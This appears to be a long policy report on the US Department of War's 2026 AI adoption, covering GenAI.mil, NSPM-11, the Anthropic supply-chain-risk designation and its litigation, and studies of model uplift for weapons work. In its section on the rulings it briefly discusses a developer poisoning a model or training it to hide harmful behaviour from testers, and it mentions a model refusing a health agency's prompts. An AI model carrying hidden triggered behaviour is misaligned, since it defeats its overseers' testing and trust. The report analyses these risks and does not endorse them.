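The funding rule comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. It was one of three coordinated memoranda that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. He wanted one of them, GenAI.mil, to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models "at all classification levels". Another project, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

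The memorandum's most concrete demand is that the newest models be ready for the Department to use within 30 days of public release. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange this with vendors and to make it a primary criterion in future purchases, writing that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also told officials to reuse security approvals from other parts of the Department more quickly, instead of repeating the work. He justified speeding up the process by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). He gave no evidence for this comparison. The memorandum covers both drafting travel policy and planning attacks, and the comparison is harder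 to accept for planning attacks.

The additions to GenAI.mil took much longer than 30 days. The Department announced the ChatGPT partnership in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected the service to open in early July, but it opened at the end of August, more than six months after the announcement. Grok, which the Department had agreed to add around December, took even longer.

This does not quite show that the Department missed its target. Setting up a new vendor's environment is slow, but replacing an approved model with a newer version in the same environment may take much less time. A better test would be how soon GenAI.mil receives each new version of Gemini, which has been on the platform since it launched. The Department's announcement of ChatGPT Mil names no model version, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind the public service it was. As of late September 2026, Mazol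 was still saying that the Department was "going to" make the move to secret and top secret networks.

Even if the Department always met the target, it would still get new models up to a month after the public. During that month, a foreign engineer with an ordinary commercial account could be using a newer model than an American officer handling CUI. Most of the delay comes from protecting the officer's information, and the engineer may have no such information to protect.

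### Adapting a model to military data

A commercial model is trained on a great deal of public text, but that text doesn't show which spare parts a particular squadron has. The simplest way to supply such information is to include the relevant documents with the question. Users of ChatGPT Mil can upload files, group them into projects and create "custom GPTs", which are saved instructions and documents for a repeated task. None of this changes the model's weights, so the Department can delete the documents or limit who sees them, and can replace the model without losing the files and instructions.

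By April 2026, staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents. The CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, the Department's search tool for its own policy documents, to the portal in June.

Developers can go further by training a special version. Anthropic offers models called Claude Gov, which it mentioned when announcing its 2025 agreement. OpenAI offers custom models for national security "on a limited basis". Special training can help a model with unfamiliar terms or change which requests it refuses. But the developer must repeat at least part of the work when a better general model comes out, which makes the 30-day target harder to meet. The training may also leave traces of sensitive data in the weights, where they are hard to find and remove.

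### What NSM-25 and NSPM-11 ordered

The Department was already pushing for speed when the President made it policy for the whole national security workforce on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum replaced NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. The White House complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", a charge that Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) calls debatable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

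Although NSM-25 emphasized safety, it also favored adopting AI. Its full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, mentions American leadership in AI and "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives" before safety. NSM-25 told the Department and the Director of National Intelligence to form a working group on AI procurement within 30 days. The group was to recommend changes to the government's purchasing regulations within 210 days of the memorandum. It was to look for ways to buy AI faster while keeping checks on safety risks, and to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. A framework issued with the memorandum prohibited some uses of AI and required extra precautions for others that could do serious harm.

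NSPM-11 orders agencies to work closely with industry so their staff can widely use the best frontier models "without delay". Within 120 days (by October 3, 2026), the Department and the intelligence agencies had to revise their procurement processes so they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. The stated aim is "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. Officials also had 90 days to write a plan for giving agencies enough computing power, including a test range for AI, and 120 days to begin sharing data and models that several agencies need.

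Under NSM-25, a group was to recommend better rules, while NSPM-11 required agency heads to change their own processes and set a goal for them. But NSPM-11 did not define the gap. An agency could measure it in days since release, in test scores, or by whether a model can handle documents of the same length. Hegseth's 30-day standard is clearer but applies only to the Department.

NSM-25 probably wasn't much of an obstacle to GenAI.mil. The memorandum remained in force until June 5, 2026, and by then the portal had grown from no users to well over a million. Michael blamed unclear rules and the lack of an obvious place to go, and said that officials "just blew through that". NSM-25 may have slowed more sensitive uses, for which its framework required more work. For office tasks, a portal and an order from the Secretary seem to have been enough. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11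 refers to "surging demand", which suggests that NSPM-11 was partly a response to growth already under way.

NSPM-11 also does little for defense manufacturers. It defines the "national security enterprise" as the Department, the intelligence agencies and other government agencies with a national security role. A company that makes missile parts is outside that definition, so the order to close the gap does not cover its engineers. The memorandum mentions the defense industrial base only in a passage on securing AI developers, who may receive technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". BIS had argued in 2024 that defense manufacturers needed frontier models, but by 2026 the White House was ordering models for government staff and leaving manufacturers to obtain their own.

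NSPM-11 will probably affect contractors mainly through the obligations it creates. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, including one that no company be able to switch off a system the military depends on.

### What contractors do with the models

A contractor's employee may use a model that the Department provides. Hegseth's launch email, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, described GenAI.mil as available on the desktops of "all military personnel, civilians and contractors". "Contractors" here presumably means contractor staff who work on the Department's networks, not everyone at the companies that sell to it. The CDAO claims that these groups have cut many tasks "from months to days", but does not name the tasks or explain how they were timed.

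A contractor may also build a model into a product it sells. Palantir did this with Claude, which let people in the Department use the model on classified work through software they already had. The Department may then depend on a developer with which it has no direct contract for that product. Replacing the model can also mean changing the contractor's software. In his January memorandum, Hegseth tried to reduce this dependence by telling program managers to require designs that let other companies connect or replace parts "without prime contractor support".

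Finally, a company can use models in its own offices and factories, which is closest to what BIS meant by an input to defense production. Meta said in November 2024 that Lockheed Martin had added Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to its internal AI system for tasks such as writing code and analyzing data. Meta also said that Oracle was using Llama to bring together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. These examples describe specific uses by named companies and are more relevant than the drone and radar software that BIS cited. But they are Meta's own claims, made in an announcement promoting Llama, and Meta gave no figures for time saved or errors made.

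Engineering design is the use with the most obvious military value. Michael told DefenseScoop that AI could help with the aerodynamics, physics and mathematics of a new weapon, and help engineers more quickly build "digital twins", computer models that let them test a design before building it. This was an ambition, and he gave no example of a weapon that engineers had designed faster. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop weapons, so a missile designer could not have relied on every vendor's models.

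Before ChatGPT Mil launched, an OpenAI official suggested that military logisticians could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transportation requirements. The suggestion is not evidence that anyone had used it this way. Repairing software vulnerabilities is another likely use, but a contractor would have to show the model its source code, and a weapon system's code may be too sensitive for a commercial service.

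The most specific claim of time saved comes from inside the Department. Michael said that someone could load the papers for an annual report to Congress into GenAI.mil and finish in five hours what would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, a saving of 97.5 percent. He offered this as an illustration, and did not mention how long people spent checking the result or whether the report was as good. The Marine Corps had told its staff in 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs". If checking took 50 hours, the saving would still be about 72 percent.

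A contractor could measure how much a model helps fairly easily by giving similar tasks to teams with and without one, then counting total hours, including corrections, and the errors that remained. Until companies publish such comparisons, it is reasonable to believe that models help with code and paperwork, because people in other industries use them for the same tasks. There is less reason to believe that models speed up weapons production, because certification, testing and parts shortages may delay a program even if engineers finish their drawings sooner.

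### Prime contractors and small suppliers

A prime contractor and a 20-person machine shop can both use a new commercial model on the day of its release for work that involves no sensitive information, such as writing a job ad. Their access starts to differ when they want to use the model with a controlled drawing. Defense contracts generally require companies to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems, and to use outside cloud services for it only if those services meet federal security standards.

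A prime contractor can negotiate with a developer or cloud company for a separate environment, has security staff to run it, and can spread the cost over many employees. If the environment cost $500,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a contractor with 20,000 engineers would pay $25 per engineer, while a shop with 20 employees would pay $25,000 per employee, probably more than the model would save per employee. The shop might rent space in an environment that a cloud provider runs for many small firms, but it would still have to work out which services its contracts allow.

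A small supplier can also run an open-weight model on a computer in its own building, so no drawings have to leave. The license may be free, but the supplier has to buy suitable hardware, keep it secure and find someone who can maintain it. A model small enough to run on affordable hardware will usually be weaker than the frontier models a prime contractor can rent.

A prime contractor could solve part of the problem by letting suppliers use its own environment. It has some reason to do this, since a late part from a small shop can delay the whole aircraft. But a supplier may not want its largest customer to know its costs, its methods or how much time the model saves it, because the customer could use that information in their next price negotiation.

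Federal spending offers some indirect evidence that larger firms have an advantage. Brookings found that funds committed to federal AI contracts rose from $261 million in 2022 to $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026, and that the market shifted toward larger firms. These firms sell AI to the government, but they face some of the same fixed costs for security and contracting as manufacturers that use it.

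Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor the public text of NSPM-11 orders the Department to give small suppliers access to a model. The Department could give them access by opening a separate part of GenAI.mil to companies that handle its CUI. It would then have to decide which of its more than 200,000 suppliers qualify, vet the users, and keep one supplier's drawings away from its competitors. It would also need more computing capacity, and Stanley says it doesn't have enough even for its own staff.

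## Who decides what the military may do with a model it has bought

Even with a contract, a security authorization and enough computers, a military office may not be free to use a model for a particular job. The supplier may have trained the model to refuse certain requests. If it hosts the model, it can block a request or close the account. The supplier can also write limits into the license, which bind the buyer even where the supplier has no technical control. And it can decline to provide the next version, which matters when models fall behind within months.

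In 2026 the Department of Defense was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks when a disagreement over license limits led the department to drop the company and label it a national security risk. Much of the public record comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27.

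### What Anthropic could control

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic delivered the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. After that, according to undisputed evidence in Lin's order, Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down. To update Claude Gov, it had to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers tested before approving. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not interfere with answers.

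Lin therefore called the terms of use "a purely contractual limit". They were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, letting a weapon choose and attack people without a human decision). If the Department had broken them, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

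Anthropic had more control over the commercial version, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025 when Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Government lawyers still cited the incident as a reason for distrust. The incident shows what a military user might reasonably worry about, even though the Department was using a different version.

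### From a contract clause to a designation

In fall 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

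Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, traded draft contract language by email from December to March. Amodei also published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two sides met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

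The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei another draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Department systems within 180 days and applied the prohibition to all contracts with the defense industrial base.

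### The rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | April 8: the court refused to suspend the designation |
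| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Further review | Government appeal of the March ruling, put on hold to await the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Under the Department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk.

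Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. After Anthropic described how it delivered the model, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which Lin attributed to the company's public criticism. She ruled that officials had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond first. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

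Lin may have relied too much on the Department's testing of each new version. A developer that wanted to hide a harmful behavior could train a model to show it only in circumstances that testers are unlikely to try. But this worry applies to every supplier, so it can't explain why the Department singled out Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary much more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in the Department's systems posed a risk the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*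 (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition.

Both rulings can stand because the 2018 Act's definition covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, while Section 3252 refers to an adversary. But both courts looked mainly at the reasons in Michael's memorandum, so the judges still disagreed about the evidence.

In its petition, Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that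 favored the executive, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 Act stands.

### The case for each side

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters elect the President and Congress, but not Amodei. Congress writes the laws of war into US law, and commanders answer for their orders. A commander also has to know before an operation whether a tool will be usable, which is hard when people can disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Even if Anthropic always said yes, a commander under attack would not want to make that call. And if eight suppliers each had their own list of prohibited uses, officers would have to remember which model was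 allowed to do which job.

Thayer (2026) made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

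Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be grave. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product is not fit for, and Anthropic had tested Claude. Amodei also wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed the last point, citing an executive who had raised questions with a software vendor about a use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

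Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Piecing together someone's life from scattered records used to take an analyst many hours, which limited how often anyone did it. A model could do it for millions of people. A promise to stay within the law would then protect people less than it used to.

The government can reply that it has its own limits. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI, Trump prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and ordered an update of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons. But a President or Secretary can rewrite such rules alone, while changing a contract requires the company's consent. That requirement makes contractual limits valuable to people who distrust the executive, and it is what the government objects to.

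The two sides were closer on what should happen if they could not agree. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Department could choose any supplier. The government's argument is a good reason for it to insist on its terms and buy elsewhere if a company refuses, but a much weaker reason to forbid a parts manufacturer from using Claude for payroll. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's announcement.

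### Whether the Defense Production Act could compel a supplier

Hegseth never carried out his DPA threat, so the courts have not ruled on it. Lin mentioned it only as evidence of inconsistency, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. The strength of the government's position would depend on what it ordered the company to do.

An order to deliver the existing Claude Gov would be the easiest to defend. Anthropic was already selling this product. Title I of the DPA requires only that the President consider a priority order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The government must find a material "scarce and critical" only if it wants to control the material's general distribution in the civilian market. Anthropic could still question the need for an order, since Hegseth had told it on February 24 that the Department "had many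 other vendors to choose from". But judges might well defer to Hegseth, as the D.C. Circuit did on the designation.

The government would find it harder to order delivery without the two limits. The Commerce Department's regulations on priority orders generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits were such terms, since they had always been part of its usage policy for the Defense Department. The government could answer that the phrase refers to terms like price and payment, and that Commerce can direct a company to accept an order regardless. The regulations were written with physical goods in mind, and makers of those goods do not usually restrict how the military uses them.

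An order to retrain Claude would be the hardest for the government to defend. The same regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained Claude would arguably be a new product. Anthropic could also argue that the government was compelling speech by dictating how its model responds, though whether training a model counts as speech is unsettled.

Retraining also faces a practical objection, because training a frontier model takes skilled people, who can resign or do the work badly. The Department would then rely on a model made by unwilling engineers, which is close to the sabotage risk Michael described. Retraining might not be necessary, because the two limits were in the contract. It would matter only if Claude Gov itself refused the Department's requests.

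So the DPA could probably secure access to a model that a company already sells, at least for a while, but it is poorly suited to making a company that objects supply a different one. Title I also lapses on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Three months after the designation, Trump turned some of the Department's position into general policy. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

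A contract clause cannot remove a supplier's ability to switch off a model hosted on its own servers. It only lets the government claim damages afterward. An agency that took the word "capability" literally would have to hold the weights on a network the supplier cannot reach. Claude Gov already seems to have met that standard, since Anthropic could not access or shut down deployed models, but many ordinary commercial services would not.

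Whether a license limit can "prevent use" is less clear. Anthropic's limits did not physically stop anyone, but an agency could argue that they were just as effective against a lawful official who obeys contracts. The drafters probably had this dispute in mind, so agencies may well read the clause broadly. On either reading, a supplier can apparently still decline to sell its next model. If the Department kept using an old model indefinitely, it would have full control of that model but would fall further behind each month.

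Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may terminate for convenience, which generally means paying for work already done, or for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement.

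NSPM-11 does not define a "pattern of conduct". The term would presumably cover a supplier that secretly altered a military model twice, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that openly rejected the same clause in two negotiations. If it did, companies would have reason to keep quiet about their objections until they had decided to leave the market.

Agencies can grant waivers of up to one year when they need a company for national security, for example to test its models, share threat intelligence or support a critical mission. The agency head must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The text does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

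Anthropic's case shows why the government might want such waivers. An agency can distrust a supplier's terms and still think the model too useful to give up or to let others have. In April, while the Department was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun deploying it. In June the government restricted exports of Anthropic's models.

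### What the designation meant for contractors

Hegseth's February announcement, taken literally, would have made every defense contractor choose between the military and Anthropic. Before Lin blocked it in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to another model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with defense. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. The company had an interest in a high estimate, but the government did not rebut it.

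The laws themselves are narrower. The regulations for Section 3252 let the Department exclude technology that a contractor must use for a sensitive system or uses to a significant extent in the work. They don't cover equipment that a contractor buys "incidental to a contract." The rule would plainly have applied to a company that built Claude into software for a military command center, but apparently not to one that used it to write job ads.

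Much of what contractors do with models is somewhere in between. A contractor's programmer might have used Claude to write part of a program already delivered to the Department. Deleting Claude from the programmer's computer would not remove that code, and somebody would have to decide whether to rewrite it. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" on work like this.

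The D.C. Circuit's September ruling did not end the uncertainty. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, had described the designation that the court upheld as blocking contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Lawyers at Blank Rome went further and suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). This may be the sensible choice for a small supplier. To keep Claude for civilian customers, it would have to separate its civilian and defense work and be able to prove it had done so, which could easily cost more than switching models. A ban limited to defense contracts can therefore lead a company to drop a model from its civilian work too.

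The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). A contractor choosing an AI supplier now has to consider both the model and the supplier's relations with the Department. The contractor may reasonably pay more for software that lets it change models quickly.

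### Replacing Claude and relying on one supplier

The Department took more than six months to replace Claude on its classified systems. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was 191 days after the formal designation and slightly past the 180-day deadline. Work on Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. The Department has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

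Six months is quick for military technology, but several generations of models can come out in that time. Staff would also have had to adjust prompts, repeat tests and learn how the new models fail while the military was fighting. The D.C. Circuit had cited the active conflict as a reason not to force an unwanted supplier on the Department. The conflict was equally a reason to avoid a forced migration, though the Department presumably judged this the smaller risk.

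Michael said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he had written the memorandum that justified removing Claude. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's tools, such as the lack of a connection to email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

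Michael was more persuasive when he argued that, whatever one thought of Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", since any supplier might fall behind. In NSPM-11, Trump likewise criticized "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to bring in models from several. A second supplier gives the Department a fallback if the first raises its price, goes bankrupt, suffers a security breach or refuses a mission. It also makes the Department's threat to leave more believable, so the Department has less need to compel suppliers.

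Approving several models does not by itself make them interchangeable. If engineers have built a targeting tool around one model, switching to another takes months of testing, even when the other is already on the network. The Department would need to test its most important tools regularly with at least two models, which would require computing capacity it says it lacks.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

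Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. OpenAI announced its own agreement on classified work within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was describing a rival that had just taken his company's place, so his judgment needs independent support. Such a layer could in principle stop a prohibited request as it happens, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. Its value would depend on who controls it and whether the Department can turn it off.

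Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so the eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks presumably accepted it in some form, though what they accepted may differ in practice. A clause that permits every lawful use does not necessarily oblige the supplier to make the model good at every lawful task, or to remove refusals the model learned in training. A company could sign the clause and deliver a model that still refuses to pick targets. The Department would then have permission to use the model for targeting, but would have to get the supplier's help, retrain the model itself or use a different one.

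## What tests show about models helping people make weapons

The refusals that can obstruct military customers exist mainly to keep other people from getting help with weapons. Their value depends on how much a model would help without them. Researchers have found that models make little difference to how beginners perform in a biology laboratory, at least with models from mid-2025. A British government institute has found a very large increase in what models can do on their own in cyberattacks. Neither result is good evidence of how much models would help a foreign state's weapons scientists.

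### Uplift as a difference between two success rates

To put a number on weapons uplift, researchers choose a task and a time limit and compare two groups of people:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the other resources available

If 9 percent of people succeed with a model and 5 percent without it, the uplift is 4 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is 1.8. A ratio can sound alarming even when both rates are tiny. The difference in percentage points can sound trivial, but if many people might try, even a small difference could mean many more successes.

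Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who attempt a dangerous project succeed using books and the internet, and that 3 in 1,000 succeed with a model. The model raises the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. If ten people try, it will almost certainly make no difference. If 5,000 people try, about 15 will succeed instead of five, and ten extra successes could be a disaster if the weapon is destructive enough. An experiment with 75 people using the model and 75 working without it would probably miss this effect, because there is a 74 percent chance that nobody in either group would succeed.

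The formula also holds constant the number of people who try. A model that makes a project look feasible could lead twice as many people to attempt it, which would double successes even if the success rate stayed the same.

How much a model helps depends heavily on which other resources it is compared with. Suppose that 2 percent of people succeed with a library, 5 percent with the internet, 8 percent with an open-weight model and 9 percent with the newest hosted model. The uplift from the newest model is then 7, 4 or 1 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The last figure is the most useful for deciding whether to put safeguards on the new model, since people it refuses can turn to the open-weight one. But if developers compare each model only with the one before, ten releases in a row could each add one point and look harmless, while together they add ten. Comparing each model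 with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the total increase.

Researchers also have to choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Tests with safeguards on show what help an ordinary user can get, while tests with them off show roughly what someone can get after evading the safeguards or obtaining the model's weights.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

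*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and gave everyone four hours of training in using models. They then randomly assigned 77 participants to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them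 goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Five tasks together modeled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). By the formula above, the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

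Other results were more favorable to the models:

- The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants.
- On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant.
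- The group with models succeeded at that task about six days sooner.
- A larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have a large effect on the average novice.

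The participants' behavior suggests why the models did not help more. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task required choosing specific materials. People with models first requested materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

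### What the trial could have missed

The models may have made a difference that the study could not reliably detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their range for the main result runs from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. At the upper end, 17 percent of people with models would have succeeded, almost 11 percentage points more than without them.

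The trial also left out parts of a real project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. This probably raised success rates in both groups, but its effect on the difference between them is unclear. If models are most useful for obtaining equipment or planning a whole project, the trial would have understated the uplift. Participants also could not study outside the sessions or ask an expert, though a determined group would do both.

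The models tested are now old. Most of the trial used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, they tested the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the small effect was not simply due to those filters.

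Two funders sat on the study's advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers that might welcome a finding of no effect. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure beforehand, and the people assessing samples did not know which group had produced them, so it would have been hard to bias the main result.

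### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

Novices gain much more from models when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which also compared novices with and without models, found that models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Its headline result, that people with models were "4.16×" more accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.4. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On one test of long written answers about virology, models made no clear difference.

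People with models often scored close to or above what a model scored alone. Where the scores are close, the person may be adding little, and the test mostly measures the model. A person can copy a model's answer into a form without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to notice when an answer is wrong and then carry out the right one by hand.

The two studies are therefore consistent, because models can give novices much better answers without making them much better at laboratory work. This matters for policy because computer-based tests can be repeated for every new model, while a laboratory trial takes months. A high score on a computer-based test does not prove that amateurs can now make a biological weapon, since the test leaves out the part of the work that Hong and colleagues found hardest for novices.

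### Developers' judgments about newer models

For the models of 2026, the public evidence on biology and chemistry comes mostly from developers. They report their tests in system cards, documents that they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds:

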